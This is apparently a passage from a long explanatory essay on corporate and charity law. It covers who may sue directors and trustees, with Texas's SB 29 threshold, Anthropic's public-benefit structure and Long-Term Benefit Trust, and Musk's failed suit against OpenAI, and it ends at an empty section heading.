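In American courts each side normally pays its own lawyers, win or lose. Shareholders' lawyers usually work on contingency, covering the costs themselves and collecting only if the suit succeeds. When a suit brings money into the company, the judge awards the lawyers a portion of it. According to the Delaware Supreme Court in *Americas Mining Corp. v. Theriault* (2012), lawyers tend to get 10 to 15 percent if a case settles early, 15 to 25 percent if it settles after serious work such as questioning witnesses, and up to a third after a trial. The lawyers in that case won a judgment of more than $2 billion for a mining company and received over $300 million.

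A 20 percent fee on the warehouse claim would be $400,000. Proving that the sale was unfair might cost more than that, and the lawyers would get nothing if the judge refused to excuse demand. They might sensibly turn the case down even though Adams plainly cheated the company. Lawyers who work for a percentage look for large losses and a good chance of winning, so a modest theft can go unpunished.

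Under the corporate benefit doctrine, judges can also award a fee when a suit brings the company something other than money, such as a new safety committee. The lawyers must show that the claim had merit when they filed it, that the company gained a real benefit, and that the suit caused it. Facebook paid shareholders' lawyers $68.7 million under this doctrine after it dropped its plan to reclassify its shares. The shareholders got no cash, but Zuckerberg could no longer use the plan to sell much of his stock and keep control.

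The lawyers still need a client with standing, often a public pension fund. The client has little at stake, so it has little reason to supervise them or bargain over their fee. The judge, who must approve any settlement of a derivative suit, has to do that instead. When the Delaware Supreme Court approved the settlement with Tesla's directors in January 2026, it cut the lawyers' fee by about $100 million.

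### Who pays, and what the company gets

Directors seldom pay these settlements themselves. Exculpation clauses remove most claims for carelessness, and insurance covers much of the rest. *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) found only 13 cases in about 25 years in which outside directors of public companies had paid out of their own pockets, even counting suits by investors over misleading statements. Tesla's directors were unusual in giving back cash and stock.

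Insurance also encourages both sides to settle. A typical policy excludes deliberate fraud only after a court has finally found that it happened, so directors who settle before trial keep coverage they might lose at trial. The shareholder's lawyers also prefer a certain fee to the risk of losing. The resulting settlement may therefore be a poor measure of how strong the claim was.

Romano (1991), in *The Shareholder Suit*, studied suits against a sample of public corporations from the late 1960s to 1987. Most of the suits settled. Only about half of the settlements included any payment, but the lawyers received fees in about 90 percent of them. Romano concluded that lawyers were the main beneficiaries. Her data are old, and the largest recoveries have grown a great deal since, as the first Boeing settlement suggests, but small settlements like the one in the El Pollo Loco case still occur.

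Settlements that change only a company's governance are hard to value. A company may agree to separate the jobs of chair and chief executive, or to add a committee it was going to create anyway, and the judge has no dollar amount to compare with the lawyers' fee. The reforms in the first Boeing settlement were more substantial than most, but they later helped the directors defeat the second suit.

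### Are these suits a nuisance?

Critics of shareholder litigation argue that companies pay to get rid of weak claims. Suppose a suit has a 5 percent chance of recovering $10 million, and the company would have to spend $5 million to defend it. The claim is worth $500,000 on average, but the company would save money by settling for $2 million. Lawyers who know this can file weak suits just to collect settlements.

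The best evidence for this view comes from suits over mergers, which are usually direct. For years, shareholders' lawyers challenged most large deals, then settled for a few extra paragraphs of disclosure and a fee for themselves. In a 2016 case about the property website Trulia, the Court of Chancery refused to approve such a settlement. The lawyers wanted up to $375,000, and the shareholders would have given up their claims for information the judge thought was of little use.

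Supporters of the suits answer that the size of a plaintiff's holding has nothing to do with whether the claim is good. Richard Tornetta owned nine Tesla shares when he challenged Elon Musk's 2018 pay package, then worth up to about $56 billion. The Court of Chancery ruled for him after a trial, although the Delaware Supreme Court restored the package in December 2025. Larger holders could have brought the same case but did not. An index fund that sues pays for the suit, while rival funds with the same shares benefit for free. A suit may also deter other directors from self-dealing, such as selling their own warehouses to their companies, and studies of settlements cannot measure that effect.

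Neither side of the debate over ownership thresholds can measure its main claim very well. But Delaware's judges curbed merger suits without such a threshold, by refusing to approve bad settlements. Derivative suits also have to survive the demand test before the expensive part of the litigation begins. An ownership threshold adds a filter based on plaintiffs' wealth.

### Texas's 3 percent rule

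Texas adopted such a filter in 2025 with Senate Bill 29 (SB 29). The law lets a listed company set a minimum stake, up to 3 percent of its stock, that shareholders must own to bring a derivative suit. Some unlisted companies with more than 500 shareholders may do the same. Shareholders can combine their holdings to reach the minimum, according to Sidley's *Texas Corporate Litigation Reforms Take Hold*. Tesla set its minimum at 3 percent in May 2025.

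Southwest Airlines did so too, and its bylaw led to the first court ruling on the law. In April 2025, Vladimir Gusinsky, who owned 100 shares, sent the board a demand over its decision to end "Bags Fly Free", the airline's policy of free checked bags. SB 29 took effect a few weeks later. The board amended the bylaws two days after that and then refused the demand. Gusinsky sued in July, according to Jones Day's *Federal Court Upholds Texas's Stock Ownership Threshold for Shareholder Derivative Claims*, and a federal judge in Texas dismissed the case on March 17, 2026.

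Gibson Dunn's *Federal Court Enforces Texas SB 29 To Bar Derivative Suits* (2026) puts the number of Southwest shares at about 491 million. Three percent of that is about 14.7 million shares, or 147,000 times what Gusinsky held. (Sidley gives the threshold as about 17 million, which would imply a larger share count.)

Gusinsky argued that the bylaw came too late to bind him, because he had already made his demand. Judge Kinkeade held that a demand letter is not a derivative proceeding, so only the date of the lawsuit mattered. Gusinsky also argued that the law wiped out an existing claim, which the Texas constitution forbids. The judge held that the claim belonged to Southwest, so the law took away no right of Gusinsky's own. He also held that the bylaw did not breach any contract with shareholders, who knew that the board could amend the bylaws without asking them.

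The most troubling part of the ruling concerns the plaintiff's claim that the directors adopted the bylaw to protect themselves. The judge found it "just as likely" that they were responding to the new law, and held that the claim was itself derivative, so the 3 percent threshold applied to it. A shareholder below the threshold therefore cannot get a court to decide whether directors raised it for selfish reasons. A board with no threshold in place could adopt one during the 90 days a shareholder must normally wait between making a demand and suing.

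The suit was not strong, because charging for bags is an ordinary business decision and the business judgment rule would probably have defeated the claim. That supports the brief Gibson Dunn filed for the US Chamber of Commerce, which complained of "meritless derivative litigation" by people with a "near infinitesimal interest" in the company. But the ownership threshold would also have stopped Gusinsky from bringing a stronger claim, such as one against a director who sold Southwest an overpriced warehouse.

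A plaintiff with 3 percent does have a real incentive to sue, since her portion of a $100 million recovery would be $3 million before fees. Most holders that large are fund managers, who have rarely brought derivative suits, or founders, who are often the defendants. The decision does not bind Texas's own courts, which may read the law differently. For now it makes Texas more attractive to companies, and Jones Day notes that ExxonMobil has announced plans to move its incorporation there.

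### Who can enforce a public benefit corporation's purpose?

Delaware has its own ownership threshold for one kind of claim, which involves public benefit corporations. Directors of these for-profit companies must balance profit, the interests of those the company affects and a stated public benefit. Section 365 of the corporate code creates that duty, and section 367 restricts who can sue over it.

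The plaintiffs must own, alone or together, at least 2 percent of the company's outstanding shares on the day they file. If the shares trade on a national exchange, they need the lesser of 2 percent or $2 million worth of stock. For listed companies worth more than $100 million, $2 million is the lower threshold. Section 367 applies to both direct and derivative suits, and a derivative plaintiff must also meet the usual conditions. Another section of the code lets a company require shareholders to bring fiduciary claims in Delaware's courts.

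The public has no claim under these sections. Under section 365, directors owe no duty to people just because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. Suppose a public benefit corporation promises in its charter to supply clean drinking water, then cuts back on filters to raise its profits. A family made ill by the water could sue the company over the injury, as it could sue any water company, but it could not sue the directors for neglecting the company's purpose.

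Shareholders who own enough to sue face a standard that is lenient toward directors. Directors satisfy the duty if their decision was informed and disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The water company's directors could probably defend any cut they had studied beforehand. Unless the charter provides otherwise, section 365 also prevents a failure to balance from counting as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of exculpation if the directors had no conflict of interest. An exculpation clause will therefore usually rule out damages. The shareholders' lawyers would then have no recovery to share, so they would have to persuade a judge to award them fees for a benefit to the company that might well have lowered its profits.

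The shareholder's incentive to sue is weak too. If the directors neglect the public benefit in order to make more money, her shares may rise, and a successful suit would cost her money. She has more reason to sue when they give up profit for the public benefit, but the statute protects that choice. A Delaware judge ruled in 2026 that a public benefit corporation for sale need not get the highest reasonable price for its stock, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, makes a similar point about Twitter in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Musk's offer was so high that directors of an ordinary corporation could hardly have refused it, even if they thought him the wrong owner, and a public benefit charter is meant to let directors turn down such an offer.

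Some investors might still sue to enforce the company's purpose. A pension fund that owns stock in thousands of companies loses money if one of them harms the rest, so it could gain overall from a suit that lowers one company's profits. But the fund would also need evidence. Public benefit corporations must report on their progress at least every two years, but CNA notes that the law requires no independent audit. It adds that very few cases show how courts would apply the duty.

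### Anthropic's shares

The largest test of these rules is Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models. It is a public benefit corporation whose charter purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

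The listing greatly widened the group that can enforce the balancing duty. In October, The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2 percent of which is $30 billion. But that valuation includes stock options and other shares not yet issued, and section 367 counts only outstanding shares. Those were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offering price of $83, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), so 2 percent was about $22 billion.

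Very few holders could meet that test. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, citing the company's amended prospectus, lists Dario Amodei, the chief executive, as holding about 245 million shares. That is a little over 1.8 percent of the shares outstanding after the offering. Amazon and Google did qualify, with stakes worth more than $100 billion each, but both sell Anthropic computing power and profit when it grows, so they were unlikely to complain that it was growing too fast.

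Now that the shares are listed, $2 million of stock is enough. That was about 24,100 shares at the offering price and about 17,900 at the first trade of $111.50. The table compares how much stock a plaintiff would need in a company of Anthropic's size under different rules.

| Type of company | Stake needed to sue | Value at $83 a share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Delaware company | One share | $83 |
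| Texas company with the highest threshold | 3 percent | About $33 billion |
| Unlisted public benefit corporation, balancing claim | 2 percent | About $22 billion |
| Listed public benefit corporation, balancing claim | $2 million of stock | $2 million |

Thousands of pension funds and wealthy investors can meet the $2 million threshold, although they need more shares if the price falls, as it might after a scandal that prompts a suit. Someone who first bought in the offering could not bring a derivative suit over earlier decisions. The threshold applies only to the balancing duty. If Anthropic's directors had the company buy a warehouse from one of them at an inflated price, a shareholder with one share could still sue on the company's behalf.

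### Who controls Anthropic's votes?

Shareholders who are unhappy with a board can usually try to vote it out. Anthropic's outside investors cannot. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on October 26, describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One vote a share on general matters |
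| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the board |

Only Class A and Class N shares carry a right to the company's profits. The co-founders' single Class F share outvotes all public investors combined, and each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it. The trust's single Class T share elects four of the seven directors, so public shareholders have no say in those seats, and the co-founders can outvote them on the other three. Once the Class F share is gone, the board will split into three groups with three-year terms, according to The Standard, so replacing most of it would take at least two elections.

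Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to keep the company to its purpose. The company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. The arrangements are designed to insulate them from any financial interest in the company, so they have no stake that might tempt them to put profit first. The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but they can replace the directors who can.

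*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman 2023), written by the company's outside lawyers who designed the trust, describes some of its other powers. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company. They receive advance notice of certain major decisions. They can also request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, though the company may withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' confidential data. Trustees can get much more information this way than a shareholder could under section 220, and they don't need evidence of wrongdoing first.

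The power works only if the trustees use it well. In early October, loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left the trust's directors with three of the six filled seats, and the charter in force at the time let the chief executive break a tie.

### Who can enforce the trust?

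Most private trusts have beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees fail them, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust has none because it exists to pursue a purpose. Delaware law lets such a trust name the people who may enforce it. According to Morley and colleagues, the agreement names the company and groups of shareholders who have held enough of its stock for long enough, though they do not give the thresholds. The agreement does not name employees, customers or the public.

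If the trustees neglected the purpose, the company could sue them, but the board would decide whether to, and the trustees choose most of its members. Large shareholders could also sue, but they might well prefer trustees who did not interfere.

Shareholders may also be able to change the trust's terms. In the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority could amend them without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues call this a failsafe that protects shareholders from the trustees. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written before the listing, objected that this power might leave the trust unable to do anything shareholders disliked, and that outsiders could not check because the details were secret. On October 22, 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, a translated Wall Street Journal article, reported that the provisions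 governing the trust were still undisclosed.

The registration statement followed four days later. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If he is right, the final decision rests with people who work at the company, many of whom own a great deal of its stock. They may care more about its purpose than outside investors would, but they would also bear much of the cost of slowing down.

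Suppose a rival is about to launch a powerful model, and Anthropic's board approves an early release before safety tests are complete. On the day Anthropic went public, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident in its systems and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A fund with $2 million of stock could sue the directors for failing to balance profit against the company's purpose. The directors would answer that they had read the available test results, had no personal interest in the launch and thought that falling behind a less careful rival would be worse for humanity. Under section 365, that defense would probably succeed. The trustees could act faster by replacing directors before the release, without having to prove anything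 in court. People outside the company who feared the model could not force the trustees to do so.

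## Who can sue when a charity abandons its purpose?

Usually only the state attorney general can sue a charity for abandoning its purpose. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust names the people who may enforce it, but an ordinary charity has no such list. Courts and legislatures have let a few other people sue, including Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, as a nonprofit and gave it about $38 million. In 2026 he took OpenAI to trial for abandoning its founding purpose, and he lost because he had waited too long to sue.

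### Why the attorney general represents the public

Suppose a doctor leaves $10 million to a charity to run a free clinic for poor residents of her town. Over fifteen years the trustees add paying patients, then cosmetic surgery, until hardly anyone gets free care. The doctor is dead, and all the trustees support the change.

A private trust needs beneficiaries whom a court can identify, but a charitable trust has to benefit an indefinite group, such as a town's poor. No particular resident has a right to treatment at a charitable clinic, so none can claim that the trustees took something from her. The public bears the loss, and the attorney general represents the public. American attorneys general inherited this job from the English attorney general, who protected charities on behalf of the Crown.

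Courts also had practical reasons for barring everyone else from suing. If each of the town's 20,000 residents could sue, the clinic might spend its endowment on lawyers, two judges might give the trustees conflicting orders, and sensible people would refuse to serve as trustees. A public official can turn away harassing complaints, but he can also turn away good ones, and a resident generally can't get a court to make him act.

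### Directors and trustees

In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the California Supreme Court ended the state attorney general's exclusive power to sue when a charity abandons its purpose. A minority of the college's trustees had sued the majority for turning a school of osteopathy into an ordinary medical school. The court let them sue because trustees are few and already have a duty to manage the charity, so their suits don't carry the risk of harassment that suits by the general public would. It found "no rule or policy against supplementing the Attorney General's power".

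Section 5142 of California's Corporations Code now lists the people who can sue over a breach of a nonprofit corporation's charitable trust:

- the corporation, or a member suing in its name
- an officer
- a director
- a person with a "reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in the assets
- the attorney general, or anyone to whom he grants relator status

A reversionary interest is a right to get property back, for instance if a charity's clinic closes. Private plaintiffs must notify the attorney general, who may join the case.

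A dissenting director knows more than any outsider, but her colleagues may be able to vote her out. This happened to a director of a California foundation after she sued other directors over their management of it. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that she could continue the suit after losing her seat. A director who has already left the board cannot start one. The exception does not help in the clinic's case because no trustee objects.

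### Members

Some nonprofits, such as clubs and professional associations, have members who elect the board. In California a member can sue in the corporation's name under rules much like those for shareholder derivative suits, including a demand requirement. New York also requires the plaintiffs to make up at least 5 percent of a class of members.

People who belong to an organization in a looser sense may have no such right. In *Weaver v. Wood* (1997), members of the Christian Science church accused its directors of wasting money on television and other media. Massachusetts's highest court held that they lacked standing and that the matter was for the attorney general. Many charities have no members, or make their directors the only members.

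### Relators

A relator is a private person who sues in the attorney general's name, with his permission and usually at her own expense. This helps when the attorney general thinks a complaint is sound but lacks the staff to pursue it, but not when he disagrees with the complaint. He can also normally take back control of the case. California rejected Musk's application for relator status against OpenAI, as OpenAI (2025) noted when it asked the court to rule in its favor without a trial.

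### People with a special interest

Under the special interest doctrine, a private person can sue over a charity if her stake in it is distinct from the general public's. In *Standing to Sue in the Charitable Sector* (1993), Mary Grace Blasko and two colleagues identified five factors that judges weigh when they apply it:

1. how extraordinary the challenged act is, and what remedy the plaintiff wants
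2. whether the charity or its directors committed fraud or other misconduct
3. whether the attorney general is available and effective
4. what kind of group the charity benefits, and how the group is related to it
5. the particular circumstances of the case

In *Hooker v. Edes Home* (1990), the trustees of a home for poor elderly widows in Washington, D.C., wanted to close it. The city's highest court let women who were eligible to live there sue, because they belonged to a small, clearly defined group and the closure threatened the charity's existence. New York's highest court had reached a similar result in *Alco Gravure v. Knapp Foundation* (1985), where employees of certain companies challenged a plan to dissolve a foundation that existed partly for their benefit.

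A resident who might one day need the free clinic would probably fail this test, because many other residents could make the same claim. A patient in a long-term treatment program there would have a better chance, particularly if the trustees had lied about their plans and the attorney general had ignored her letters. The doctrine works poorly against gradual drift, because judges are most willing to apply it to a single drastic act, such as a sale or a closure. A clinic that admits slightly fewer free patients each year may never take such a step.

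### Donors

Courts also traditionally refused to let donors sue, because they held that a gift belongs to the charity once it is given. In *Carl J. Herzog Foundation v. University of Bridgeport* (1997), a foundation had given money for scholarships in nursing and related fields. The university later closed its nursing school and, according to the foundation, moved the money into its general funds. Connecticut's highest court held that the foundation could not sue because it had not reserved the right to when it made the gift.

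In *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center* (2001), a New York appeals court let a donor's widow sue on behalf of his estate to enforce the terms of his gift. R. Brinkley Smithers had promised a Manhattan hospital $10 million for an alcoholism treatment center. After his death the hospital decided to sell the center's building, and it emerged that the hospital had also been drawing on his endowment for other purposes. The attorney general negotiated a settlement, but Smithers's widow thought it too lenient. The court reasoned that the attorney general represents the public, whose interests may differ from those of a donor who wants the charity to follow his instructions.

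Legislatures have since moved toward the New York view. Section 405(c) of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law of 2000 that most states have adopted in some form, lets the person who creates a charitable trust (its settlor) sue to enforce it. The Code covers trusts, so it may not help a donor who writes a check to a nonprofit corporation. California has not adopted the Code, and its cases are mixed. In *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), a state appeals court let a donor sue over its claim that the university had not filled a professorship in heart and chest surgery with a qualified person. In *Patton v. Sherwood* (2007), another state appeals court called it well established that a settlor who keeps no reversionary interest cannot sue.

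Donors make good enforcers because they know what they asked for and can often afford to sue. The arguments against them are that they have usually taken a tax deduction in return for giving up control, and that their heirs could hold a charity to outdated instructions for generations. A donor may also have private reasons for suing, as OpenAI said Musk did.

### Musk's gifts to OpenAI

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit based in California. Its charter committed it to technology that would benefit the public, which it would "open source" (publish for anyone to use) "when applicable". The facts that follow come mostly from FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the January 15, 2026 decision in which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial.

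Musk gave OpenAI $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million for office rent between 2016 and September 2020. He never signed an agreement setting out conditions. In 2017 the founders concluded that they needed more money than donations would bring in. Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, and the others leaned toward creating a for-profit affiliate. That September Musk told them to "either go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman sent similar assurances.

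But in private notes from November 2017, which came out in discovery, Brockman wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a social mission.) Musk left the board in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary that capped its investors' returns, and it moved its employees and nearly all of its intellectual property there. Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion that July, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023.

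Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that case in June, and filed a new one in federal court on August 5. He argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust on the conditions that OpenAI would be open source and stay a nonprofit. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit*, reports that he wanted the $150 billion to go to a charitable trust and the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure.

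Neither attorney general with authority over OpenAI joined Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. California's attorney general denied him relator status, and Delaware's told the court in a brief that she was reviewing OpenAI's restructuring herself. Both reached agreements with the company in October 2025.

### Did Musk have standing?

Musk first asked Gonzalez Rogers to block OpenAI's conversion while the case went on, and she refused in March 2025. Courthouse News reports that she found only a series of emails, with no contract or gift document. She called it a "toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, and noted evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. But Local News Matters quotes her as saying that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion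 does "significant and irreparable harm", and she offered to hear that claim early.

She ruled the same year, in a footnote, that Musk had standing as a settlor. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, which led to the fullest argument about donor standing in the case.

OpenAI relied on *Holt*, where the court listed the people who can object to a use of trust property as trustees, beneficiaries and those with a reversionary interest. Musk had disclaimed any reversionary interest. The Restatement (Third) of Trusts, an influential summary of trust law by the American Law Institute, lets settlors sue. But its drafters acknowledged that this departed from tradition, and OpenAI argued that no California court had accepted the change.

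Gonzalez Rogers disagreed. *Holt* had adopted the earlier version of the Restatement into California law, and California courts now treat the later version as its update, so she saw no need for them to approve it phrase by phrase. She also pointed out that the donor in *L.B. Research* had no right to get its money back. If the university broke the terms, the money would go to another of the state's medical schools.

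OpenAI had two further arguments about the gifts themselves. One was that Musk had given mostly through donor-advised funds, accounts at Vanguard and Fidelity. Donors to these funds get an immediate tax deduction, but the fund legally owns the money and they can only recommend which charities should get it. In *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, discussed in Tax Notes' *Donor Lacks Standing to Sue Over Management of Donor-Advised Fund* (2021), a court held that a donor could not sue over the management of such a fund. The judge in Musk's case distinguished *Pinkert* because that donor was complaining about the fund's fees, while Musk was suing the charity that received the money. No one could name an instance in which a fund had failed to follow his advice. She thought that ruling otherwise would prevent donors from suing over a large share of charitable gifts.

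OpenAI also argued that a gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust. Every donor expects the charity to follow its charter, OpenAI said, so if conditions that merely repeated its mission were enough, any donor could claim to be a settlor. Gonzalez Rogers answered that a gift to a hospital for medical research can create a trust, even though the hospital already does such research. She left for trial whether Musk had attached his conditions at all.

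OpenAI's objection is serious. A donor who gives to a hospital for research limits how it may use the money, because hospitals do many other things. Asking a nonprofit to remain a nonprofit adds little restriction. If that request is enough to let a donor sue, a charity with 100,000 donors may have 100,000 potential plaintiffs, the same prospect that led courts to bar suits by the public.

The judge said Musk also had standing under section 5142, because of his special interest and an "arguable quasi-contractual interest". She applied the section even though OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, because its assets and activities were in California. OpenAI had said no court had ever done so. All of these are one federal trial judge's readings of California law and do not bind the state's courts.

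### The trial and the verdict

The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. Musk testified that he had lent OpenAI his money, time and reputation. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control, stopped funding OpenAI when they refused, and sued only after it succeeded and he had started a rival, xAI. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

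The nine jurors served only as advisers, because the claims were equitable and the judge had to decide them. On May 18, 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, they unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Under the verdict form, that finding ended their deliberations, so they never considered whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust or whether Microsoft had helped it do so. The judge accepted the verdict immediately and adopted it in an order two days later. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot.

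Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal, The Decoder (2026) reports. He could not appeal immediately because his antitrust and competition claims were still pending in the same case. On May 19 he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the charity claims. By mid-August she had not entered one and he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese law firm's review of the case. The appeal in International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* is xAI's, in a separate trade secrets dispute. Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, such as when Musk should have known about the change. If he appeals, OpenAI can raise standing again as another reason to uphold the result.

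The verdict therefore settled that Musk's claims were too old, but left open whether his gifts created a trust, whether OpenAI broke it, and whether a donor like him can sue in California state courts. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to police nonprofits. Musk was unusually well equipped to sue, with insider knowledge, vast wealth and a competitor's motive, but he still did not get answers to these questions.

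### How time limits work against slow change

The time limit for suing, or statute of limitations, starts to run when a claim "accrues", normally when the last element of the wrong occurs. Under the discovery rule, it starts only when the plaintiff knows of the wrong, or knows enough that a reasonable person would investigate. Musk had three years to bring his charitable trust claim, which he filed on August 5, 2024, so he would lose it if the period had started before August 5, 2021. The limit for unjust enrichment was two years, so the cutoff was August 2022. The cutoff for the claim against Microsoft, which he added in November 2024, was November 2021.

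| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2018 | Altman sends Musk draft terms for a for-profit arm |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces the for-profit subsidiary |
| July 2019 | Microsoft agrees to invest $1 billion |
| September 2020 | Musk makes his last payment and says Microsoft has in effect captured OpenAI |
| March 2021 | Microsoft invests $2 billion more |
| **August 5, 2021** | **Cutoff for the charitable trust claim** |
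| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion |
| August 5, 2024 | Musk sues in federal court |

Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and had hidden how far it had gone. In 2019, Altman told him about the subsidiary and said its investors "should never expect a profit". OpenAI did not tell Musk that the cap on profits exceeded $250 billion or that it had moved nearly everything out of the nonprofit. Musk said the breach became complete, or at least visible, only with the 2023 investment. The jurors did not explain why they disagreed, but Musk's complaints from 2017 and 2020 were obvious evidence that he had been suspicious for years.

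Anyone who watches an organization drift from its purpose risks suing too early to prove a breach or too late to meet the filing deadline. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have replied that the nonprofit was still in control, that returns were capped and that the mission had not changed. A judge might well have found no breach yet. By 2023 the change was much easier to prove, but the early warnings had already started the limitations period. A donor who asks questions and accepts reassurance can therefore end up worse off than one who noticed nothing, because the time to sue may start running earlier.

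Two doctrines soften the time limit on suing. *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions* (2013), which Gonzalez Rogers cited on when a claim accrues, concerned a customer who said Canon overcharged him month after month for a leased copier. The California Supreme Court treated each bill as a new wrong with its own time limit. By the same reasoning, if the clinic's trustees misspend $100,000 every year for fifteen years, a plaintiff with a three-year limit could recover the last $300,000. The rule helps less if the trustees sell the clinic's building in year two, because the sale happens only once, even if its effects are permanent. OpenAI's transfer of its staff and technology looks more like the sale.

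The other doctrine applies only to trusts. Traditionally, the limitations period for suing the trustee of an express trust does not start until the trustee openly repudiates the trust and the beneficiary learns of it. The rule suits cases of gradual change, because an organization that drifts from its purpose usually still claims to follow it. Courts apply the rule less readily to claims for damages over a particular decision, and many states now have statutes that start the period when a trustee sends a report disclosing the facts.

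The attorney general often has more time to sue. Under an old common law rule, time limits do not run against the government unless a statute says so, and some states still follow it for suits that protect the public. A California statute gives the state's attorney general ten years from the date a claim accrues to sue a charity, its trustees or its directors. If the attorney general had sued OpenAI on the day that Musk did, the suit could have covered claims dating back to August 2014, more than a year before OpenAI existed. Musk might have been able to claim the same ten years if California had made him a relator. The verdict against Musk does not bind either attorney general, because neither was a party to the case.

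## How much do attorneys general do with their power over charities?

Attorneys general in most states probably don't do much with their power over charities, though nobody has counted how often they act. An attorney general can investigate a charity, recover its money, ask a court to replace its directors and try to block its sale. But most offices have only a few people to oversee thousands of charities. California and Delaware made unusually heavy use of these powers when they reviewed OpenAI's restructuring, which they allowed in October 2025. A year later California sued OpenAI under other laws.

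### What the powers are

An attorney general's authority over charities comes from both old judge-made law and statutes, so it varies by state. The table shows how the main powers apply to the free clinic that drifted into cosmetic surgery.

| Power | What the attorney general could do about the clinic |
|---|---|
| Registration | Require yearly accounts, which might show income from paying patients |
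| Subpoena | Compel the trustees to hand over patient numbers, minutes and emails |
| Restitution | Seek repayment of money the trustees misspent |
| Removal | Ask a court to replace the trustees |
| Dissolution | Ask a court to close the charity and pass its assets to a similar one |
| Review of conversions | Object if the clinic tries to become a business or sell itself to one |

Subpoenas give attorneys general much better information than shareholders get. An attorney general can ask for all of a charity's emails on a subject without first proving a need for any particular one, although the charity may resist.

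Restitution goes to the charity, not its donors. If the clinic could no longer operate, a judge could use the cy pres doctrine to direct the money to something close to the doctor's original purpose, such as another free clinic nearby.

Reviews of conversions matter because they happen before the money is gone. Many states adopted them for nonprofit hospitals in the 1990s, when for-profit chains were buying many hospitals. If the trustees wanted to sell the clinic's $8 million building to a surgical company for $5 million, an attorney general who heard about the sale in time could insist on a fair price or ask a judge to stop it. An attorney general who heard about it three years later would have to sue the trustees for $3 million they might not have.

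The attorney general often will not hear about such a change in time. *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott, Boris and colleagues, 2016) examined the notice rules for 44 attorneys general. About 43 percent were entitled to notice when charities merged, 41 percent when a charity dissolved voluntarily, and roughly a third when one sold its assets. Only 14 percent were entitled to notice when a charity amended its articles of incorporation, the document that states its purpose. In most states, then, a nonprofit corporation could rewrite its purpose without having to tell the official who is supposed to enforce it. The clinic's trustees changed what the clinic did without amending its documents, so even a rule requiring notice of amendments would not have applied.

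### How many people do the work?

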